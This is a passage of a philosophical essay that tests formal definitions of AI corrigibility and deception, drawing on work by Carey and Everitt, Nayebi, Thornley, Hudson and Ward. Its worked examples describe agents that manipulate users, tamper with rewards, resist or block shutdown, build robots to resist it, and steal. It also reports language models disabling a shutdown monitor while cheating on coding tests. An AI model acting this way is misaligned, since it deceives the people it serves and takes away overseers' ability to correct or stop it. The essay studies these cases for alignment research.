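Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and a policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious benefits the human, by nearly the same proof as before. But a shutdown aligned policy need not be shutdown instructable. Suppose the chatbot manipulates the user into reversing their request, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It then stops exactly when the conversation is bad for the user. This policy is shutdown aligned and gives the same expected utility, 1/2, as respecting and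 obeying, but it is not corrigible, since the chatbot manipulates its user and disobeys every instruction.

The trick works because the chatbot knows both the request and how it has distorted that request, so it can infer what the user wants. Carey and Everitt suggest that a system unsure what people want may have to let them give an accurate instruction and then follow it. Their theorem on this point is weaker than it sounds, because its assumptions can hold for a shutdown-aligned policy only if the human never asks for shutdown.

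We can tell obedience apart from a good guess by asking what would happen if the human changed their mind. Alexander Turner proposed this test in 2020, called it non-obstruction, and suggested that it explains why people want corrigible systems. In Carey and Everitt's version, we imagine a range of changes to what the human values and how they act on it. A policy is non-obstructive if, after each change, the human does at least as well with the system as they would if it shut down.

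A chatbot that manipulates the user and inverts their requests fails this test. Suppose the user comes to care only about the chatbot doing as they ask, so that running is worth 1 if they asked it to continue and −1 if they asked it to stop. The chatbot still does the opposite of every request, so it runs only when asked to stop. This happens half the time, which gives an expected utility of −1/2, compared with 0 for shutdown.

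Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance, meaning that a human who was vigilant before the change is still vigilant after it. A policy that is obedient and ensures vigilance still meets both conditions after such a change, so by the earlier argument the human does at least as well as with shutdown. If a policy fails either condition, there is a possible human for whom that failure is enormously harmful. The equivalence does not require caution. The system that took over the hospital's records can be non-obstructive, because −5 is better than −10.

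This result resembles a closing theorem because it shows that two differently worded conditions coincide, but vigilance appears in both, since it also limits which changes of mind count. Non-obstruction is also a doubtful requirement for corrigibility. An agent that never resists or manipulates anyone might work so fast that it does damage before anyone thinks to stop it. Such an agent is obstructive, but many people would still call it corrigible.

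### A squeeze on eight policies

Carey and Everitt's chatbot is simple enough to try a squeezing argument on, though they don't attempt one. The chatbot has two first moves and four ways of responding to a request, which gives eight policies. The table applies their definitions as written. All eight policies are cautious, because stopping always gives the user 0.

| First move | Response | Expected utility | Obedient | Vigilant user | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned |
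|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Obey | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Respect | Do the opposite | −1/2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Respect | Always stop | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Respect | Always run | 0 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulate | Obey | −1/2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manipulate | Do the opposite | 1/2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulate | Always stop | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
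| Manipulate | Always run | 0 | No | No | No | No |

The informal notion here is corrigibility about shutdown. We can use obedience as the wide condition, since a chatbot that keeps running after its user tells it to stop doesn't seem corrigible. Four policies are obedient. We can use shutdown instructability as the narrow condition.

Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability admits three policies: the chatbot respects the user and obeys, respects the user and always stops, or manipulates the user and then always stops. One would expect manipulation to make the user less vigilant, which would rule out the third policy. But Carey and Everitt calculate the human's expected utility from what the system will actually do. If it is going to stop anyway, the user can't do better by asking it to, so even a manipulated user who fails to ask counts as vigilant.

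Nayebi words vigilance differently, requiring the human to ask for shutdown whenever they would do better with shutdown than with the system going ahead. A manipulated user who dislikes the conversation but doesn't ask the chatbot to stop fails this requirement. The two versions differ only when the system would stop without being asked, but this difference excludes the third policy and leaves the expected two.

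With Nayebi's version of vigilance, the wide condition admits four policies and the narrow condition admits two. The gap is the two chatbots that manipulate the user, one of which then obeys while the other always stops. Soares and colleagues' second criterion forbids manipulation, so we can add "does not manipulate" to the wide condition. Both conditions then admit the same two policies, which completes the squeeze.

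The squeeze would fail with Carey and Everitt's own wording. This chatbot, which manipulates its user and then always stops, would meet the narrow condition but not the revised wide condition, so at least one of the two informal premises would have to be false. The premise that shutdown instructability suffices for corrigibility is more likely to be false, because the chatbot manipulates its user.

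Some people would also want to exclude the harmless chatbot that always stops. Thorstad and Thornley both require an agent to pursue its goals competently when nobody is shutting it down. Adding this requirement to both conditions leaves only the chatbot that respects its user and obeys.

### Why the gap closed so easily

We only had to check eight cases to prove that the two conditions coincide. They coincide because Carey and Everitt called one of the example's two first moves "manipulate" and defined it as the move that reverses the user's request. In this model, not manipulating the user and keeping the user vigilant are therefore equivalent.

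Suppose we give the chatbot a third move, flattering the user into paying for a subscription without affecting their judgment about when to stop. The subscription reduces the user's utility by 0.2, but only if the conversation continues. If the chatbot flatters the user and then obeys, a user who enjoys the conversation gets 0.8. A user who doesn't enjoy it ends it and gets 0. The policy is obedient, vigilant and cautious, with an expected utility of 0.4. It meets the narrow condition even on Nayebi's wording, although the chatbot manipulates its user.

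We can see this is manipulation because the example describes it as flattery that gets the user to pay. In a real system, someone would have to decide which messages are manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. Whether a message fits this definition depends on what the system intends and how the influence works, which a purely behavioural definition leaves out. Two chatbots could send the same message and receive the same request, even though only one was trying to get around the user's judgment.

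Another influential account defines manipulation as influence that its target is not aware of, or could not easily become aware of. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this definition includes some influence that isn't manipulation and misses some important kinds of manipulation. If hiding how the influence was produced were enough, any influential text whose AI authorship wasn't disclosed would count as manipulative. People also sometimes manipulate each other openly, for instance by making someone feel guilty. "No hidden influence" therefore can't simply replace "does not manipulate" in the wide condition.

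### Does a corrigible system have to obey?

Whether obedience is safe as a wide condition depends on what "shut down" means. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has handed its work to other agents could achieve nothing. They think shutdown should ideally mean that the system stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user. If S = 0 meant an immediate power cut, a corrigible system might well fail the obedience condition.

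Even with a sensible meaning of shutdown, not every notion of corrigibility requires obedience. Thorstad is mainly concerned with circumstances where the agent's actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. A chatbot that ignored a request to end a harmless conversation wouldn't violate a notion of corrigibility limited to those circumstances. Someone who uses obedience as the wide condition has already chosen a stricter notion.

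*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser condition, under which an agent may resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. A looser condition is usually easier to defend as a requirement, but it would also admit more policies that nobody would call corrigible, so the closing theorem would be harder to prove.

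### Manipulation that the narrow condition permits

Shutdown instructability is meant to resemble the four criteria of Soares and colleagues, and it does in several respects. The system must shut down when asked, its subagents must stop too, and the request must take effect, so a system with a broken shutdown button does not qualify. But Soares and colleagues also want an agent to tolerate attempts to alter it, and to repair safety measures in general. A shutdown instructable system could resist retraining, or leave a broken activity log unrepaired, as long as it still shut down on request. Carey and Everitt concentrate on shutdown because a system that has stopped is unlikely to resist further corrections.

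Manipulation is the more serious difference. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threatening or deceiving the human, or by withholding information. But it can still manipulate people about other things if it does enough good to compensate. Their example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 and the manipulation does 10 worth of harm, the human is better off letting the system continue, so a vigilant human doesn't have to ask for shutdown. The second criterion forbids this manipulation however much good comes with it. A system can therefore be shutdown instructable without being corrigible as Soares and colleagues describe it.

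The squeeze could reasonably be limited to corrigibility with respect to shutdown, much as the squeeze on secure information flow covered only leaks of what secret users do. Manipulation to obtain computing power would then fall outside the notion, at least until the system used that power to resist shutdown. But Carey and Everitt also mention a system that manipulates the human into being vigilant, for example by frightening a careless user into paying attention. This manipulation does concern shutdown, and the system still meets all three conditions if it does enough good to make up for it. Anyone who uses shutdown instructability as the narrow condition would have to accept that such a system is corrigible.

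### Using the human's true utility

Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that outputs a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. It maximises any reward the designers choose, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. Because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, the designers need to know that function to apply the algorithm directly. If they knew it, they could build a system that maximises it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. People want corrigible systems largely because developers may get the utility function wrong, and Carey and Everitt accept that this requirement makes the algorithm an unsatisfactory solution.

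This doesn't stop shutdown instructability from having an exact extension. Nobody could check Kreisel's wide condition model by model either, but his narrow condition was derivability, and anyone can check a derivation. For the chatbot, the wide condition is easier to test, since obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values. A tester can show that a system isn't corrigible by catching it ignoring a request, but would have to know what is good for the user to show that it is corrigible.

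Approximations may help. Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human, or that developers could train the system to explain its plan's consequences. To encourage caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible side effects, which doesn't require exact knowledge of what people value. But vigilance has to hold with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short. Carey (2024) says in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that there is still no theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular of how to give a system an incentive to tell its overseer everything the overseer needs to know.

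Defining caution in terms of utility also makes it doubtful as a requirement for corrigibility. Carey and Everitt let 0 stand for whatever level of utility the human requires. Suppose a town depends on an AI system to run its electricity network, and even an orderly shutdown would leave people below that level. The system then fails the caution condition, even if it did nothing to make itself indispensable and would stop as soon as someone asked.

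### Corrigible with whom?

Because Carey and Everitt's definition applies to a policy paired with a human, a careless user can make the wide and narrow conditions diverge again. Suppose the chatbot respects and obeys its user and manipulates no one, but the user never asks it to stop. The chatbot then meets the revised wide condition but not the narrow one.

In a squeezing argument, the informal notion would therefore also have to apply to pairs of a person and a system, as in "this person is in control of this system". But people usually understand corrigibility as a disposition of the system alone. A chatbot doesn't become less corrigible when a careless user replaces an attentive one, although the new user may have less control over it.

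Dropping vigilance would make the definition depend less on the human, but the definition would no longer guarantee benefit. For example, if 60% of careless users dislike the conversation, a chatbot that respects and obeys them gives an expected utility of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

Another option is to require the policy to be shutdown instructable with every possible human. But if a human never asks for shutdown, only a chatbot that always stops meets Carey and Everitt's definition, and no chatbot satisfies Nayebi's wording. The requirement would have to be limited to humans who pay reasonable attention, and someone would have to say how much attention is reasonable when the system itself may influence what people notice.

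## Corrigibility defined by goals and preferences

Carey and Everitt's definition depends on how attentive the human is. Another approach is to specify what the agent is aiming at, so that it stays corrigible even with a careless overseer. Nayebi starts from five requirements, which paraphrase the ones that Soares and colleagues placed on a utility function:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
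2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The list leaves out repairing safety measures and covers only manipulation involving the button, so it defines a narrower notion of corrigibility than the original four criteria do.

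### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In the game, an assistant with a plan can carry it out, turn itself off, or wait for a human to decide whether to allow the plan. The assistant's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

Suppose the plan is worth 1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out has an expected value of −0.2, and turning off has a value of 0. If the human knows which kind of plan it is, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.6, because the human will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. An assistant whose goal is to help the human therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

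This reason can disappear when the human knows less. Suppose the assistant can see that the plan is good, but the human can't tell and switches off anything they can't judge. Acting is then worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, so the assistant bypasses the switch even though it shares the human's goals. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied games in which each side sees things the other does not, and found that giving either side more information can make the assistant wait more often or less often. One reason is that the human also learns something about what the assistant has seen from its decision to wait.

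Nayebi uses a one-round version of this game. The assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or turn itself off. It can also send the human a message.

### Why a single reward can fail

Nayebi first argues against giving the agent one ordinary reward to maximise over time. The argument concerns environments with three features:

- a shutdown action, after which the agent's reward is 0 forever
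- a tampering action, which sets every later reward to a constant more than twice the highest genuine reward
- some states that people consider catastrophic but that give the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi's no-go result is that no reward function meets all five requirements in every environment of this kind. If staying on is worth more than 0, the agent won't choose to shut down. It will also tamper whenever it can. For example, if genuine rewards are at most 1 per round and the agent values each round at 90% of the one before, honest work is worth at most 10 in total, while tampering to get 3 per round is worth 30. The agent will also accept a catastrophe if that is the only way to get a large enough reward.

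The tampering step assumes that the agent counts the altered reward as a real gain. An agent that judged the future by its present standards would see no benefit in changing the meter. The result therefore applies to one kind of maximiser and doesn't show that every agent with a single scale of value is incorrigible.

### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi instead gives the assistant five separate utilities and adds them together, with the largest weights on safety. The task utility lies between −B and B, and the last column gives a set of weights that works when B = 1.

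| Utility | How it scores the assistant | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or turning itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0, minus the average change in how achievable a range of other goals is | 5 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, from −B to B | 1 |

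Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and let c be the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. Besides being in descending order, the weights have to satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

With c = 0.5, the weights in the table satisfy all three, since 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4.

Nayebi's main theorem is that every policy that maximises the weighted total meets the first, second, third and fifth requirements in the one-round game. The fourth doesn't apply, because the assistant has no chance to build other agents. The proof shows that an assistant that sometimes acts without waiting would do better by always waiting. Each time it waits instead of acting, its deference score rises from −1 to 1, which adds 20 to the total. At worst, it loses 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, so it still gains at least 1.

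The same reasoning rules out lies. Replacing a lie with a true message gains 12 and loses at most 7, a margin of at least 5. Avoiding even the smallest impact penalty gains 2.5 and loses at most 2, a margin of 0.5. The best policy therefore always waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and pursues its task only within those limits. The proof assumes that some true message, or silence, has no impact.

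### What happens when the assistant is imperfect

A real assistant would learn these utilities approximately and would not maximise them perfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in its estimate of the total, and let ε_ctrl be how far its policy falls short of the best one. Nayebi combines them as ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model and proves that the chance of a failure is at most ε times the sum of the inverses of the three margins. A failure here means acting without waiting, turning itself off, lying or having an avoidable impact. In the example, the bound is

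(1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5)ε = 3.2ε.

The bound holds because every failure lowers the assistant's total by at least the relevant margin, so an assistant that comes close to the best total can't fail often. If both errors are 0.01, then ε is 0.05 and the chance of failure is at most 16%. An error of 0.01 is small for a total that can vary by as much as 47. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't tighten the bound, because it would also multiply the errors by ten.

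The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. Let γ be the value the assistant places on a reward in the next round, as a fraction of the same reward now. Each margin must also exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible size of the total for one round. In the example, M is 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below 1/121, or about 0.8%.

Other weights don't help much, because no choice of weights allows γ to be 0.1 or more. The weights ranked above α₄ must all be larger than it, so M is more than 4.5 times α₄, while the impact margin is always less than α₄. Nayebi suggests capping rewards to get around this limit when γ is large.

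Such a short-sighted assistant also loses little by misbehaving later. With γ = 0.005, the example weights and only three rounds, the bound on the chance of failure is about 270,000ε. The theorem therefore gives a plausible narrow condition for one round, but guarantees little about an assistant that works for a long time.

### How a weighted sum avoids the no-go result

In a 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi explains why the no-go result does not apply to the weighted total, even though it is a single number. The gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a ranking, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a lie or for skipping the wait.

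That explains why the task can't outweigh safety, but the no-go result covers any single reward, including a weighted sum. The weighted sum also avoids that result because the environment is a one-round game with no tampering action, where the assistant gives up no future rewards by letting someone switch it off.

Suppose we add an action that fixes the assistant's total at 40. Waiting and telling the truth score at most 17, so an assistant that counted the tampered total would take the new action, however large the gaps between its weights. The impact utility in the 2026 version includes a penalty for changes to the assistant's own values, but the whole utility can subtract at most 5 in the example, which is too little to prevent the tampering.

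### Corrigible agents that do not wait

To use Nayebi's theorem in a squeezing argument, we can take the narrow condition to be that a policy is optimal for utilities of this kind, with suitable weights. The domain then still contains only policies. The closing theorem would have to show that every corrigible policy is optimal for such utilities, but some corrigible policies are not.

Suppose a homeowner tells a gardening robot on Monday that it may water the plants every evening. The robot does so without asking again, leaves its switch alone, and stops as soon as anyone tells it to. Most people would call this robot corrigible, but it scores −1 for deference every evening.

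This possibility doesn't arise in the one-round game, where the assistant can only wait, turn itself off, or act and disable its switch in the same move. In the game with several rounds, it can act without waiting and without disabling the switch. Nayebi's definition of a corrigible policy for that game permits this move if it doesn't interfere with the switch or weaken human control more than doing nothing would, but the theorem about failures counts it as a failure. So the construction isn't necessary for corrigibility, even by Nayebi's definition.

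It may also not be sufficient. Among the true messages with no impact, the assistant sends the one with the best result for its task. Suppose it scores 1 if the human approves a software update and 0 if they don't. The human would approve the update 90% of the time if the assistant reported only that all the tests ran, but 20% of the time if it added that four of them failed. Both reports are true, and the assistant sends the first because it leads to approval more often.

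Nayebi says the impact utility blocks statements that are true but steer people towards irreversible outcomes. Under that utility, the misleading report may carry no penalty if the update is easy to reverse. The second of Soares and colleagues' four criteria forbids attempts to mislead the programmers, even if the result can be undone.

### Why benefit cannot be the wide condition

Benefit to the human won't work as the wide condition, even though one might expect a corrigible system to at least leave people no worse off. Nayebi uses two examples to prove that neither benefit nor corrigibility implies the other.

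In the first example, carrying out the plan is worth −2 to the human and shutting down is worth −1. The assistant waits and tells the truth, but the human carelessly approves everything. The human therefore gets −2, even though the assistant meets every requirement that applies to one round. The outcome would be the same if shutting down were harmless, with a value of 0, because the human would still approve the plan.

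In the second example, the plan is worth a small positive amount and shutting down is worth 0. The assistant says nothing, disables its switch and carries out the plan. The human benefits, but the assistant is clearly not corrigible.

The first example rules out benefit as a wide condition, and the second rules it out as a narrow one. Nayebi can still guarantee benefit by assuming that the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, which makes the assistant shutdown instructable. But those assumptions are about the human and the situation, not the assistant's goals.

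### What an agent has to give up to leave the button alone

Nayebi's utilities are one way to make an agent leave its switch alone. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks more generally which agents will try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents will often try to do so if they meet some innocent-looking conditions.

Thorstad sets out the first theorem in detail. An agent can leave the button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make the pressing more likely. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

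- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button, only about what follows.

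If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed over what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it reliably tries to keep the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it tries to get the button pressed.

Suppose the human has a 50% chance of pressing the button if the agent does nothing, and the agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4, the expected value is 7 for doing nothing, 9.4 for lowering the chance and 4.6 for raising it, so the agent lowers it. If shutdown is worth 12 instead, the expected value is 11 for doing nothing, 10.2 for lowering the chance and 11.8 for raising it, so the agent raises it.

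Thornley's results also cover cases where an agent must give something up to interfere. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that patience makes the problem worse, because a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

The contrapositive of the first theorem gives a wide condition. If an agent never interferes with its button in either direction, it either has no preference between continuing and shutting down or violates at least one of the six assumptions.

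An indifferent agent acquires a preference as soon as its prospects change slightly. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips is indifferent between stopping now and making five more. It prefers six to five, so it prefers making six more to stopping. To avoid acquiring a preference this way, the agent needs what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives small improvements to either option. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between two very different careers may have a preferential gap, because a slightly higher salary in one of them wouldn't settle the choice.

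Thornley's theorem allows a corrigible agent to have complete preferences if it breaks one of the theorem's other assumptions, and some corrigible agents appear to do so. A paper on shutdown as a game between a human and a machine nevertheless presents incomplete preferences as a requirement in its title, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). (In a non-Archimedean utility, some considerations outweigh any amount of others.)

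Thorstad objects to the last of the six assumptions, that the agent doesn't care about manipulating the button. He compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that values doing what people ask may prefer to continue when nobody has objected but prefer not to interfere once asked to stop. It cares about the difference between obeying and disobeying, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The request may also change what the agent expects to happen, because a human who asks it to stop probably has a reason.

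Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a reliable enough aversion to manipulating buttons. This may well be true, but it concerns how to build a corrigible agent rather than what corrigibility requires. Nayebi's assistant, for example, ranks every outcome on a single numerical scale, so its preferences are complete, yet it leaves its switch alone because it gets a large reward for waiting. Incomplete preferences are therefore not a wide condition for corrigibility.

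### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until it shuts down, and its length is how long that takes. Of two trajectories that end at noon, such an agent may prefer the one in which it makes five paperclips to the one in which it makes four. It has no preference between either of these and any trajectory that ends at one o'clock.

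Thornley argues that this agent need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent never completely rules out any trajectory length. Resisting may give a 99% chance of a long trajectory and allowing shutdown a 1% chance, but both lengths are possible either way. The agent is then choosing between gambles that cover the same lengths, and it can have preferences between those.

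The next step is a principle Thornley calls neutrality. An agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything to make some lengths more likely than others. In Thornley's example, a shop gives away an ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference between any of the flavours won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

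| Choice | Short trajectory | Long trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 |

Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A neutral agent compares the two choices separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the trajectory is short or long, so it allows shutdown.

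Thornley generalises this with a condition called "resisting shutdown is costly". It holds when, for every available way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for the agent at every length and better at one or more. Under this condition, a neutral agent never resists shutdown if it never picks an option that it likes less than another available one. Thornley expects the condition to hold almost always, since resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals.

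### When a neutral agent resists

Neutrality alone does not give a narrow condition. One of Thornley's exceptions is an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient spot, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. This agent gives up nothing by resisting, because it would have built the factory there anyway. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block all of them by accident.

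A second exception arises because surviving can be evidence of power. If the agent resists and survives, it may conclude that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips in the next period instead of two. Resisting is then better for it when the trajectory is long and worse when it is short, so neutrality doesn't determine whether it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer to resist with few resources, and in the worked example this raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%.

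The third exception involves planning ahead. An agent is about to see a coin toss, and will earn $3 late in a long trajectory if it wins the toss. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if it wins. Without the robot, its average earnings in the long trajectories are $2.50. With the robot, a larger share of the long trajectories follow a win, so the average rises to $3.33. Earnings in the shorter trajectories are the same either way, so a neutral agent builds the robot. Thornley thinks such commitments will usually be costly or easy to notice, but an agent that builds a machine to resist shutdown is not corrigible.

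The narrow condition therefore has to specify that resisting shutdown takes resources, which depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its preferences. With that added, the argument covers only tolerance of shutdown. It can conflict with Soares and colleagues' third criterion, that a corrigible agent tends to repair its safety measures. Mending a broken shutdown button takes resources and makes an early shutdown more likely. A neutral agent whose goals don't include working buttons would leave it broken to save resources, which is also why it wouldn't break a working one.

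### How useful a neutral agent would be

Thornley wants an agent to pursue its goals competently as well as allow shutdown. Neutral agents can invest for the future, but they can be reckless. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it will still be running is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing gives $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft, since it wouldn't resist.

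*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training. By Thorstad's account, the agents collected coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button lengthened the game. The training rewarded them for varying the game's length at random and for collecting as many coins as possible at whichever length they got. They came close to the maximum on both measures.

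Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on the second measure and still collect less than it could. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that picks between them at random with equal odds collects 50.5 coins on average, but it counts as perfectly useful because it does as well as possible at each length. An ordinary agent would choose the long game every time and collect 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Whether the loss matters for the squeeze depends on how much competence, if any, the sharpened notion of corrigibility requires.

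### What lies between the two conditions

Thornley's work supplies both the wide and the narrow condition that a squeezing argument needs, though he doesn't present them that way. The wide condition is that the agent either has no preference between continuing and shutting down or breaks one of the six assumptions. The narrow condition is that the agent is neutral, resisting shutdown has a downside for it, and it never picks an option that it likes less than another available one.

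Some corrigible agents meet the wide condition without being neutral. Nayebi's assistant is an example, since it would give up some success at its task to wait. An agent that stops because it values obeying requests may be another.

The wide condition also admits agents that nobody would call corrigible. An agent that enjoys disabling buttons for its own sake meets the condition because it violates the sixth assumption. An agent with circular preferences that happens to resist shutdown also meets it. No closing theorem could connect the two conditions as they stand, because these agents meet the wide condition but not the narrow one.

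A stronger wide condition would have to specify which assumption a corrigible agent breaks and how. Requiring that the agent prefer not to interfere with the button would exclude the agent that enjoys disabling buttons, but it would also exclude Thornley's neutral agent, which has no such preference and just sees no point in interfering. Corrigible agents seem to leave the button alone for different reasons, so it is hard to find a requirement on preferences that they all meet.

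### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives another construction, which takes almost any goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. Suppose an agent wants to reach a target. On the way, it has to cross a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time, but it can detour to press a button that prevents these requests. Going straight there and refusing any request is worth 10, detouring is worth 9, and going straight there while accepting requests is worth 5.

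Hudson's new goal scores each route by what it would have been worth if the agent had refused all requests, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and accepting scores 10.1, going straight and refusing scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent receives its score when it chooses, so a later shutdown doesn't reduce it. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and stops if asked. Until someone requests a change, it performs as well as an agent with the original goal.

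Hudson also tried describing such a goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% of the time under the transformed one. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation changes how a model responds to correction but leaves its original goal in place.

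Hudson defines a *corrigible* goal as one for which the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates could never change that goal. An *interruptible* goal must also give the same best actions whether or not an update might cut an action short. Hudson proves that, if the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, every interruptible goal scores only the agent's present choice, not its consequences. The converse follows from the definitions, because if consequences don't affect the score, nothing that happens later can change which choice is best.

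So two differently worded conditions pick out the same goals, as they would in a closing theorem. But both admit the goal of smashing a shutdown button whenever one is in reach. An agent with this goal doesn't care about the future, so protecting its goal from updates wouldn't change what it does. Hudson's transformation doesn't help, since the transformed agent would accept updates while still smashing the button. To serve as a narrow condition, the construction must require that the original goal place no value on interfering with shutdown. Thornley needs a similar restriction, because an agent that values resisting for its own sake wouldn't see resisting as a sacrifice.

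## Honesty as not deceiving

Nayebi's assistant could get a software update approved by leaving out the failed tests. It wouldn't have lied, but most people would say it had deceived the human. One could therefore define honesty as not deceiving anyone.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), philosophers usually define lying as asserting something to someone without believing it, and deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. A lie therefore doesn't deceive if nobody believes it, and a true statement chosen to mislead can deceive without being a lie. Jokes, fiction and role play contain falsehoods that aren't lies, because the speaker isn't asserting them. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that some philosophers require an intention to deceive, while others count causing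 or maintaining a false belief as deception and think that omissions can matter too.

### Defining belief and intention

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed a formal definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception*. It applies to causal influence diagrams with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A signaller S deceives a target T about a claim φ if:

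1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. For example, you believe it will rain if you take an umbrella and would have left it at home had you known it wouldn't rain.

For intention, the question is the same as for the coffee-fetching robot: whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues later turned this into a formula. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative it could have followed. Roughly, the agent intends to cause the outcomes O if

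E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with O as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances satisfies this. The last clause excludes side effects. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the payout were guaranteed, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends the payout. Guaranteeing the destruction of the car wouldn't change his mind, so he doesn't intend that.

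### A bluff with numbers

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and otherwise 0. The signaller earns 2 if the target spares it, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

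In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending, because the target spares it, but only 1 by retreating. The target earns 0.9 on average by sparing a signaller that defends, and would earn 0.1 by attacking it.

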